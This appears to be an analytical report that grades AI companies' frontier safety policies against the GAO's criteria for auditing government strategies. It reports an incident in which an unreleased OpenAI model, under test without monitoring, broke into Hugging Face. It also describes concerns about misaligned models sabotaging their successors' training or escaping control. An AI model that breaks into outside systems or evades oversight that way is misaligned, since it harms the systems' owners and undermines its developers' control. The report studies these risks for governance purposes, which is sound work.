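# Grading AI companies' safety policies by the standards of public-sector strategy audits

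## Strategy audits and AI companies' safety policies

A strategy audit examines whether a strategy document contains what people need to guide, fund and check the work it describes. Government auditors review national plans for counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemics this way. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published broadly similar documents. These safety policies set out how each company will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. This report assesses whether the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would satisfy an auditor of government programs.

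### What auditors do with a strategy

An audit institution is a public body, independent of the government of the day, that examines how governments spend public money and run their programs. The United States has the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Britain has the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, and the European Union has its Court of Auditors. Their independence rests on arrangements such as terms of office. The head of GAO serves a single fifteen-year term, and a president who dislikes the office's findings cannot simply dismiss its head. GAO has little power to compel anyone. It publishes recommendations and later checks what the agency did. Pressure to act on them comes from Congress, which reads the reports and controls the budget.

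In a financial audit, auditors check whether an agency's accounts fairly present its income and spending. An agency can pass and still achieve nothing, so audit institutions also do performance audits, which assess whether a program works and is worth its cost. A strategy audit is a type of performance audit that auditors can do much earlier, before there are results to assess. They compare the strategy document with a fixed list of what such a document should contain. GAO's list has six broad characteristics, from purpose to implementation.

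Legislators have several reasons to want strategy audits. Congress has often required the strategy by law, and its members want to know whether they got a workable plan or promotional material. The work is usually split among several agencies, none of which is responsible for the whole, and a committee voting on the funding wants to see who will do what. Audits are also useful for rare disasters, because results arrive too late or never, while the plan can be inspected now. If a government prepares for a biological attack for ten years and none comes, that is only weak evidence that the preparations were good. The same problem applies to AI companies' safety policies, which mostly concern catastrophes that have not happened.

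An agency can write an admirable strategy and ignore it, or do good work from a thin one, so a grade based on the plan alone cannot establish whether the work is going well. A high grade means that an outsider could use the document to follow the work and notice when it goes wrong. For an AI company, the grade does not measure how safe the models are.

### How a safety policy works

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, describes these policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* as protocols for keeping the risks of building and releasing the most advanced models at an acceptable level. The core promise of each policy is that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the company will have certain protections in place before going further.

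OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins by naming the risks it covers. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas where it thinks AI could contribute to harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. The company deals with lesser harms under other rules.

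For each risk, the company then describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the policy calls for stronger protection. Companies use abilities because they can test for them before releasing a model to the public, whereas harm shows up afterwards. The thresholds are easiest to compare for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. OpenAI's threshold is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at help to people with low to medium resources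 that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. All three thresholds concern what the model adds, because a determined person could already learn a good deal from other sources.

AI companies' labels for risk thresholds are not equivalent. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and reserves "Critical" for qualitatively new dangers, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Level" for its ordinary threshold for severe harm, which in biology is closer to OpenAI's "High". The company has added a lower "Tracked Capability Level" for harm that would be significant but not severe. Anthropic does not use such labels for its two weapons thresholds. One covers help with known kinds of weapon, and the other covers help with novel kinds, where the model would have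 to replace scarce, world-leading specialists.

Google DeepMind tests its models with "early warning evaluations," which estimate how close a model is to a threshold. It sets an alert level below the threshold so that it has time to react before the next full assessment. Its testers also try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, because outsiders may work harder than the company did to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI uses both quick, repeatable tests that can keep up with frequent releases and slower, deeper ones.

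OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge limits to what the tests can show. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its main policy, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Anthropic (2026) recorded in the policy's version history that in February 2026 it had judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

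The last part of the promise is the safeguard, a measure that reduces the chance or the harm of misuse, theft or misbehavior of a model. Some safeguards operate while people use the model. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls for trusted users who have exemptions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers and perhaps remove the caution the company trained into it. Google DeepMind measures this protection on a scale from the research institute RAND, in which higher levels are meant to stop stronger attackers. It recommends the second level for its biological threshold, with additions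 against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. It recommends the fourth level for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI.

OpenAI ties its safeguards to two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them while it is still in development. When OpenAI wrote the policy, it had not yet worked out what safeguards would be adequate for Critical, so the policy requires it to halt further development until it has. OpenAI came close to applying this rule on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Such uncertainty is typical of these decisions. OpenAI writes in its governance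 framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not show that the model was below it.

Thresholds are often only loosely tied to safeguards. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific safeguards. It may also judge a release acceptable partly because other companies' models are already as capable and less well protected. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk one company adds given the risks that others' models already pose. In a February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An auditor would want to know which sentences in these documents bind the company and which describe a hope, and this is not always easy to tell.

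### Where the policies came from

METR introduced the idea of these safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on September 19, and OpenAI (2023) followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest edition, counts it as the third frontier company to adopt one. Days later, sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks stating which severe risks they considered intolerable and how they would avoid them. Google DeepMind (2025) later called the commitments an important step toward common standards. METR's survey, conducted when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2, counted twelve developers with published policies.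 Companies began adopting these policies voluntarily, but California and the European Union now have disclosure rules that overlap with them in part.

### The documents to be graded

Most of these policies, like most government strategies, have companion documents. Anthropic keeps its dated goals in one document and its risk assessment in another, so grading the main policy by itself would mark the company down for omitting things it has published elsewhere. Each grade therefore covers the safety policy together with the companion documents used to carry it out.

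| Company | Document | Edition | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Thresholds, planned safeguards, rules for reporting and governance |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Revised October 19, 2026 | Safety goals, against which the company says it will grade itself |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports | Latest known: August 2026 | Periodic assessments of the risks of its models |
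| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and how the company decides |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 | How the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and how the company decides |

As far as is known in early December 2026, these editions were current. Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2 and still listed version 3.4, the ninth edition in under three years and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of goals the company has completed, altered or dropped, records several removals on October 19. The latest known risk assessment is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development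 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October Roadmap includes a plan for another policy on how fast AI development should proceed.

OpenAI's main policy is by far the oldest of the three. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and it applied that framework to Astra in August. No third version is known. Parts of the policy now look dated. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Less than sixteen months later it could no longer rule out the higher of its two cyber levels. This does not make the policy obsolete, because OpenAI wrote it with stronger models in mind, but an auditor would certainly ask when anyone last checked its assumptions.

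In July, the list of versions on Google DeepMind's safety page ended at 3.1. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, fits that version because it assesses critical and tracked levels separately, and the company introduced tracked levels only in 3.1.

That report arguably belongs in the set, since it shows the framework applied to a particular model. It is excluded because it covers a single release, and the reports that the other two companies publish with their new models are excluded for the same reason. Anthropic's Risk Reports are included because the company's policy requires them and they cover its models together. This distinction is defensible, but it may be unfair to Google DeepMind, which has one document in the set while Anthropic has three, because the method gives credit only for what a company has written down.

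GAO developed its criteria for governments, which spend taxpayers' money and answer to a legislature, and none of these companies asked for its approval. A company might fairly object that the standard doesn't suit it. But the companies publish these policies so that outsiders will rely on them, and those outsiders need to know much the same things as a congressional committee does, including what the problem is, what the organization will do about it, by when, with what money, and who is accountable if it fails.

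No audit institution is known to have graded any of these documents, so the grades in the following sections have no official standing. They come from comparing the published texts with GAO's criteria. An audit team could also interview staff and request internal papers, and might well reach different grades.

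## How auditors grade a strategy

GAO's criteria for strategies date from 2004. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven new or updated national strategies on terrorism and related threats. A House subcommittee asked GAO what an effective national strategy should contain and whether these seven contained it. GAO answered that February in testimony titled *Combating Terrorism* (Yim, 2004), which listed six characteristics that GAO was still using twenty years later.

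### Where the list came from

GAO had no accepted standard to use. Congress had prescribed the contents of only two of the seven strategies, and its requirements for the two differed. The money laundering strategy had to include three-year budget priorities and an assessment of whether the funding would be enough. The national security strategy had to describe the country's interests, commitments and military capabilities.

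The auditors therefore collected requirements from many sources. They started with those two laws and the rules for other plans, such as the national drug control strategy. They added the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires federal agencies to write strategic plans with goals and to report on their performance. They read the recommendations of three commissions Congress had set up to study terrorism and national security. They also read work by research organizations such as RAND and Brookings, White House guidance on management, textbooks on strategic planning and GAO's own past audits. Finally, they consulted GAO's economists and experts from two of the commissions.

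The auditors used their judgment to choose among these items, favoring those that had support in law or executive guidance and appeared often in other sources. They then ordered them from conceiving a strategy to carrying it out. Yim called the result a first effort that might evolve.

The list reflects what lawmakers, commissioners and auditors wanted from a strategy. GAO did not test whether strategies with these features achieve more than strategies without them. The case for the list is partly that many sources agreed on it and partly common sense, since it is hard to hold anyone to a plan with no dates or named people.

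### The six characteristics

Under each characteristic GAO lists examples of elements, 38 in all.

| Characteristic | Elements |
|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology (7) | Statement of purpose; comparison with other strategies; main activities covered; guiding principles or theories; what prompted the strategy; how it was written; definitions of key terms |
| Problem definition and risk assessment (3) | The problem, its causes and its setting; a risk assessment covering threats and vulnerabilities; the quality of the data, including gaps and unknowns |
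| Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures (7) | The end result wanted; a hierarchy of goals and objectives; specific activities; priorities, milestones and outcome measures; specific performance measures; a process for monitoring and reporting progress; the limits of the indicators |
| Resources, investments and risk management (9) | Resources and investments needed; their types; their sources; economic principles, such as weighing benefits against costs; ways of allocating resources; "tools of government"; the importance of fiscal discipline; links to budgets and similar documents; principles of risk management |
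| Organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination (7) | Roles of specific federal bodies; roles of state, local, private and international bodies; who leads, supports or partners; a framework for accountability and oversight; possible changes to the organization; processes for coordination; how to resolve conflicts |
| Integration and implementation (5) | Links to other national strategies; links to the plans of the organizations doing the work; details of specific federal, state, local or private plans; guidance on implementation; details of supporting plans, such as those for staffing |

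"Methodology" here means how people produced the strategy, including who drafted it and whom they consulted. Definitions are on the list because people can work on the same problem for years while defining it differently. In 2002 GAO interviewed officials at a dozen federal agencies and found they had no broadly accepted definition of "homeland security".

Risk assessment and risk management fall under different characteristics, and a strategy can do the first well but leave out the second. In a risk assessment, analysts identify the threats, the weak points and the most important assets. In risk management, decision makers use that analysis to put money and people where they will reduce risk the most.

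The goals characteristic calls for a strategy to break broad goals into objectives and then into specific initiatives. In the 2002 homeland security strategy, one broad goal was to recover from attacks. It included an objective on emergency preparedness, which in turn included an initiative to prepare for chemical, biological and nuclear decontamination. A strategy should also have measures that show whether these efforts are working. An output measure counts work done, such as the number of emergency drills, while an outcome measure tracks the intended result, such as fewer deaths in emergencies. GAO wants outcome measures because an agency can run more drills every year without getting any better at saving people.

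The resources characteristic has the most elements, partly because a government often relies on money from states and private firms. "Tools of government" are regulations, tax incentives and standards that push them to spend their own resources on a national aim. The last characteristic is how the strategy fits with other plans. GAO calls this "horizontal" integration when the other plans are strategies at the same level, and "vertical" integration when they belong to the bodies that carry out the work.

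All the elements under a characteristic count equally, although some are far more demanding than others. For example, a sentence on the importance of fiscal discipline meets one of the nine elements under resources, and it counts as much as a full account of what the strategy needs, which meets another.

### What the three grades mean

GAO gives a strategy one of three grades on each characteristic. Under the 2004 rule, a strategy addresses a characteristic if it explicitly cites every element, "even if it lacks specificity and details". It partially addresses the characteristic if it cites some elements. It does not address the characteristic if it cites no elements, or only alludes to them in vague or general terms.

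A strategy can therefore earn the top grade by covering every element, even if it covers them badly. A strategy with one bland sentence on each of the nine resource elements would get the top grade. One with careful estimates of cost and staffing but nothing on fiscal discipline would get the middle grade, though any official trying to carry out the work would prefer it. The middle grade also covers a wide range, because a strategy can earn it by addressing anywhere from one to eight of the nine elements.

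Yim acknowledged that width and reported that the experts and sources GAO consulted disagreed on how specific a national strategy should be. GAO thought it unrealistic to expect details on every point from documents meant to give broad direction, though it believed more detail makes a strategy easier to carry out. GAO could grade a high-level statement of national security policy and a technical plan for protecting dams on the same scale because it gave credit for covering a topic, even vaguely.

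The auditors recorded their findings for each strategy on a grid, reviewed one another's summaries independently, and asked colleagues who knew the strategies from earlier work to check the results. The grades depended on judgment as well as counting, and some of the 2004 grades are hard to reconcile with the rule. GAO gave the National Strategy for Combating Terrorism the top grade for problem definition and risk assessment, though Yim named only three strategies that stressed the need to assess vulnerabilities, and this was not one of them. The homeland security strategy got the top grade for roles and responsibilities, though Yim also testified that none of the seven strategies defined an overarching framework for accountability or oversight, which is one of the elements. Perhaps the auditors gave credit for passing references.

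GAO later changed the wording. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), an audit of the White House's cybersecurity strategy, a characteristic is "fully addressed" if "available evidence demonstrated all aspects" of it. This evidence can include interviews and internal papers, whereas the 2004 rule is based on what the strategy itself cites. GAO also dropped the clause excusing vagueness, but did not set a required level of detail.

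GAO's list of elements also changed between 2004 and 2024. In 2004 GAO called the elements examples of what a strategy "might include", but in its grading rule it treated them as a complete set. The table in the 2024 audit lists only 20 examples and omits, among others, definitions of key terms, the framework for accountability and the resolution of conflicts.

A strategy's grade can depend on whether auditors use the 2004 or the 2024 list. For the first characteristic, the 2024 list gives only three examples: a clear purpose, a comparison with related strategies and a list of the activities covered. A strategy with all three could get the top grade. Under the 2004 list, it would get the middle grade unless it also explained what prompted it, who wrote it, which principles guided its authors and what its main terms mean.

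GAO did not keep to the shorter list either. Its auditors raised the resolution of conflicts in a draft of the 2024 report, although that element is not among the 20. The shorter list also includes only "performance measures", without the 2004 requirement that they relate to outcomes. The strategy still missed a top grade because it lacked outcome measures, so an agency that had prepared for the audit by studying the printed table would have had some reason to consider the grade unfair.

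### An audit of the National Cybersecurity Strategy

The White House issued the National Cybersecurity Strategy in March 2023, with five pillars and 27 objectives. In July it added an implementation plan with 69 initiatives. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress had created in 2021 to lead national cyber policy, was responsible for coordinating the work. GAO's audit ran from June 2023 to February 2024. The auditors compared both documents with the six characteristics, examined some of the office's internal papers and interviewed its staff.

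The auditors graded the strategy and the plan together. This helped the White House a good deal, because the plan gave the completion dates and the responsible agency for each initiative. The two documents fully addressed four characteristics and partially addressed two.

The strategy got the top grade for purpose, scope and methodology. The White House had explained why it wanted the strategy, what it covered, and how officials from many agencies wrote it after consulting companies and civil society. Integration and implementation also got the top grade. The plan had instructions for each initiative and identified other plans that agencies would have to write or revise, including the national plan for responding to cyber incidents.

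GAO was more generous on problem definition and risk assessment. The documents described hostile actors and trends in technology, but they did not contain a full assessment of risk. They identified where agencies would need to carry out assessments later. Under one initiative, for example, the agencies that oversee critical industries were to analyze the cyber risks in those industries. GAO accepted this as fully addressing the characteristic, although it wrote in the same report that the new documents only partly satisfied its 2020 recommendation for an assessment of cyber risk.

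GAO revised its initial assessment of roles and responsibilities. Its draft recommended that the cyber director's office document how the agencies would work together and settle conflicts. The office objected and sent more information about its methods of coordination. Its staff had described monthly meetings with the lead official from each agency and a process for taking disagreements up to assistant and deputy secretaries. GAO withdrew the recommendation and decided that the characteristic was fully addressed, based partly on information from officials that was not in the two published documents.

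### The disputes over results and costs

GAO explained the two middle grades at greater length. On goals and performance measures, it gave credit for the objectives, the completion date set for each initiative and the monthly checks on progress. Officials reported that they had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives due by the end of September 2023. But neither document included a way to measure whether the initiatives were improving security.

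The office's staff proposed to judge overall performance by the share of the 69 initiatives that agencies completed on time. They agreed that outcome measures would be valuable but said developing them was unrealistic at that point, because the cybersecurity field in general had none. GAO replied that some initiatives could be measured. Officials could count the threat warnings the government sends out and survey recipients on whether the warnings had improved their security. They could also track how many operations the government ran against hackers and how quickly it organized them. The Treasury was already collecting figures on the number and dollar value of ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The reported total for 2021 was about $886 million.

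Officials objected that GAO's examples were themselves output measures, and that outcome measures for cybersecurity remained an open research problem. They had a point about some of the examples. A count of operations against hackers measures work done, however fast the operations are. The ransomware figure is a better example because it concerns the harm the initiative is supposed to reduce. It still has weaknesses, since reported losses can rise because more victims come forward, or fall because criminals turn to something else. GAO's *The U.S. Now Has a National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2024), a post for general readers, makes the more modest case that knowing the size of a problem helps officials set goals for reducing it and see whether their actions are effective. The office eventually accepted the recommendation to identify initiatives that could have outcome measures and develop those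 measures, but it continued to dispute part of the reasoning.

GAO and the office did not resolve their disagreement about cost estimates. The plan had none, and the office's staff told GAO that estimating a total for the whole strategy was unrealistic because much of the cost was part of agencies' ordinary budgets. GAO asked the office to identify the initiatives likely to be expensive and estimate only their costs. One such initiative would set up a new support office in the government's cybersecurity agency, and another would have the Justice Department hire more lawyers for cyber work. An estimate would help each agency ask for funding.

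The cyber director's office then also objected that the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, restricts what agencies may disclose about future spending plans. It pointed as well to a joint memorandum listing the cybersecurity work agencies should put first in their budgets. GAO welcomed the memorandum but kept its recommendation. The disclosure objection seems a weak answer to GAO's request, because an agency can estimate what an initiative will cost without publishing the figure. It is a better reason for leaving the figure out of a public document.

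Both recommendations were still open in August 2026, according to the web page for GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024). They are priority recommendations, GAO's label for changes that could significantly improve how the government works. The latest notes on the page date from August 2025. By then the cyber director's office had described how it was developing outcome measures and expected to finish them with a 2026 update of the implementation plan. It had repeated its disagreement about cost estimates in July 2024 and had offered nothing new on them since.

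On March 6, 2026, the Trump administration released its own cyber strategy, and officials promised an action plan to go with it. Five days later, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), found no sign of the plan and called the strategy's effect on agency budgets unknown. In late July, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), an audit of overlapping rules for companies, still described the implementation plan as pending. GAO had sent questions for that audit to the cyber director's office in September 2025 and again in June 2026, but as of June the office had not provided any information.

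### Applying the criteria to companies

GAO's terms need equivalents before anyone can use them on an AI company. These are the ones behind the company grades:

| What GAO looks for | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Federal departments, agencies and offices | Named executives, teams, committees and boards |
| State, local, private and international bodies | Governments, other AI companies, outside testers and reviewers, and customers who build products on the model |
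| A law or event that prompted the strategy | A law, voluntary commitment or event that prompted the policy |
| Budgets and workforce | Spending, staff and computing power |
| Grants, loans and user fees | Rules for dividing money, staff and computing power between safety and other work |
| "Tools of government" | Ways to influence people outside the company, such as terms of use, account bans, access controls and rewards for reporting flaws |
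| Links to the federal budget | Links to a budget, accounts or a financial filing |
| Other national strategies | The company's other policies, industry commitments, laws and other companies' safety policies |
| Plans of the organizations doing the work | Companion documents and internal procedures |

Computing power belongs with the budget because safety researchers need the same scarce chips their colleagues use to train models and serve customers. A company could promise a large safety team and still leave it without the chips it needs.

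The grading omits three of the 38 elements. The first is the sources of resources, which for a government means the split between federal, state, local and private money, whereas a company pays for its safety work out of its own funds. The second is the importance of fiscal discipline, which protects taxpayers and has no clear bearing on whether a safety policy can guide anyone. The third is the details of specific federal, state, local or private plans, which add almost nothing to the other integration elements when only one organization is in charge. That leaves 35 elements: seven each for purpose, goals, resources and roles, three for problem definition and four for integration. The rest stay even where they fit a company awkwardly, because removing elements makes the top grade easier to reach.

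The company grades follow the 2004 rule. A document set addresses a characteristic if it explicitly covers every remaining element, however briefly, and partially addresses it if it covers only some. A fixed list is less flexible than GAO's recent practice, but it prevents anyone from choosing the elements after seeing which ones a company meets. Because the middle grade covers a wide range, the explanation of each grade includes which elements are present and which are missing. Rubrics for AI safety policies also exist, but GAO's list has the advantage of not having been written with these companies in mind.

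The 2024 audit helps with several borderline cases. A plan for future work counts if the company has written down what the work is and who will do it, as GAO allowed for risk assessments. The number of tests or published reports does not qualify as an outcome measure. A company does not have to estimate the cost of its entire safety effort, but it must give some idea of the resources the expensive parts require. Companion documents count in full, as the cybersecurity implementation plan did. Interviews, blog posts and press reports can help explain a policy, but they cannot raise its grade, because a company can abandon a remark made in an interview without revising anything.

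Companies have good reason to keep some details confidential, because publishing everything about how they guard their models would help thieves. GAO met the same problem with classified material, and Yim suggested that the public version of a strategy could at least describe the secret analysis in broad terms. He noted that the classified version of the strategy on weapons of mass destruction had more detail on who was responsible for what, but that he could not discuss it in a public statement. The same approach suits companies, which earn credit for a general description of a confidential safeguard or assessment but none if they leave it out. A grade of "not addressed" means that the public documents do not cover the subject, though the company may still be doing the work.

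A grade based only on public text can be too low or too high. The cybersecurity strategy might have kept a lower grade for roles and responsibilities if officials had been unable to respond to the draft, and no company has had a chance to respond to these grades. An auditor with access to staff and records can also find out whether a committee described in a policy ever meets. Someone who reads only the policy has to trust that the committee exists, so a company can gain credit for arrangements that barely function.

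## Purpose, scope and identification of risks

GAO's first two characteristics cover a strategy's purpose, its scope, how it was developed and the problem it addresses. Together they have ten elements, and the three companies address nearly all of them, often briefly. But the companies differ on basic points, such as how many people a disaster would have to kill for the policy to cover it.

### Purpose and origins

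Each company states the purpose of its policy near the start. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks and says it wants its models to do the world more good than harm. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework to track and prepare for AI abilities that create new risks of severe harm, and its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Google DeepMind describes a set of protocols that addresses severe risks and also "enables Google's AI innovation and deployment".

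Guiding principles are another of GAO's elements, and a company that wants both safety and progress needs one for trading them off. Google DeepMind's principle is proportionality. The company recommends the lowest of its framework's three security levels for models that could greatly help cyberattackers, partly because stronger security would slow innovation. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful company paused while others carried on. OpenAI sets a high bar for what counts as severe, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

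Anthropic and OpenAI also explain what prompted their current policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of that collective action problem, which it said had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI says it revised its policy in 2025 because stronger models would need safeguards that take longer to plan, more frequent releases required faster tests, more companies were building advanced models, and the field had learned from experience. New laws prompted the OpenAI governance framework. Google DeepMind writes that the "broader conversation" about such frameworks informed its own. It lists what changed in version 3.1 but does not identify a law, commitment or event that led it to write or revise the framework.

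None of the companies names the people who drafted its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews changes to the main policy and advises top management on them. OpenAI also mentions "external consultations" without saying who was consulted. These rules describe how a policy is revised more than how it was written, but both main policies are revisions, so both companies get credit. Google DeepMind leaves the review of new versions to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which is too vague to count.

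All three companies relate their policies to other documents. OpenAI is the most open about its borrowing. It cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for two of its own internal reports and credits Meta's for some of its criteria for choosing risks. Google DeepMind cites its competitors' frameworks in a footnote. Anthropic distinguishes its policy from its rules for users and from the documents it writes to comply with the law.

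### Which models the policies cover

The difficult cases are models that a company uses internally but has not released. A terrorist without access to such a model cannot get help from it. But it could still misbehave or speed up the company's own research, and someone could steal it.

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which it said dated from December 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, cites the break-in and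 the early evidence about Astra as two signs of growing risk.

Version 2 of the OpenAI framework, graded here, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to AI agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A misjudgment like the one before the break-in could therefore leave a dangerous model outside the policy. The OpenAI governance framework covers internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that the model gets around human oversight. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and release as three separate stages. That article is not in the document set, so it does not affect the grade.

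Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on all its released models every three to six months. The report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic judges that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already reported. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses such risks. These rules don't cover a model whose only new danger is in weapons design until it is released. That is reasonable if the concern is misuse by customers, but less so if the concern is theft, because a model can be stolen before release.

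Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first release outside Google, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires safeguards against misuse only when outsiders will use the model. For misalignment and automated research, it also covers "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build security systems or automate AI research. But the only full assessment with a fixed deadline is the one before external release, so Google DeepMind has no deadline for finding out whether a model that stays inside the company has reached a threshold.

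### What counts as a catastrophe

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to cover the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves statutory definitions, including California's, to separate compliance documents. The policy's clearest indication of scale is a footnote that limits the novel-weapons threshold to weapons that could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.

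OpenAI has two numerical definitions of catastrophic risk. Its main policy covers harm to thousands of people or losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore meet the framework's definition but not the main policy's. OpenAI explains that the main policy reflects its own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. That is defensible, but employees have to know which definition applies to each decision they make.

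Google DeepMind has the most thorough glossary, with entries from alert thresholds to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is acceptably low. But it does not define "severe" harm or the lesser "significant" harm that it added in version 3.1. The difference matters because a model needs a safety case if it reaches a threshold for severe harm, but not if it reaches only the lower level.

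A plain-meaning definition has no numerical threshold, so nobody can argue that a plot to kill 900 people falls just below it. But it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company left out something it should have covered. An auditor would probably prefer OpenAI's numbers, despite the inconsistency. All three companies define enough of their terms to get credit under the 2004 rule, which does not require good definitions.

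### The risks each company names

The lists overlap most on biological weapons and automated AI research. They differ most on cyberattacks and manipulation.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Threshold and a lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Under research in the main policy; named in the governance framework | Grouped with chemical and biological weapons |
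| Cyberattack | No threshold | Tracked | Threshold |
| Misaligned systems and loss of control | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Related abilities under research in the main policy; "loss of control" in the governance framework | Lower tracked level, in the same group as automated research |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Two thresholds |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed from the main policy in 2025; named in the governance framework | Exploratory threshold |

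A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic is mainly concerned about sabotage. It thinks that in the near term this is most likely to happen inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence on their safety. OpenAI uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

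Anthropic's list is the shortest, and its most surprising omission is cyberattack. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for such a model. Anthropic writes that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its rules for users and its research on social effects address other concerns. This explains the list's length but not the omission of cyberattack. The listed threats are only a minimum for the Risk Reports, so Anthropic can assess cyber risks there without changing the policy.

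Anthropic's list is broader than the others in one respect. Its threshold for automated research includes fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. But for now the company tests only for the automation of AI research.

### How a risk gets on the list

OpenAI has the clearest rules for choosing risks. OpenAI tracks a risk in its main policy only if it passes five tests:

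- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** testers can measure abilities that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the policy's definition of severe.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause this harm, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to prevent it from following.

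When OpenAI introduced these tests in April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies but does not track. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, are large. It removed persuasion from the policy altogether because persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI said many problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to ban political manipulation under its other rules.

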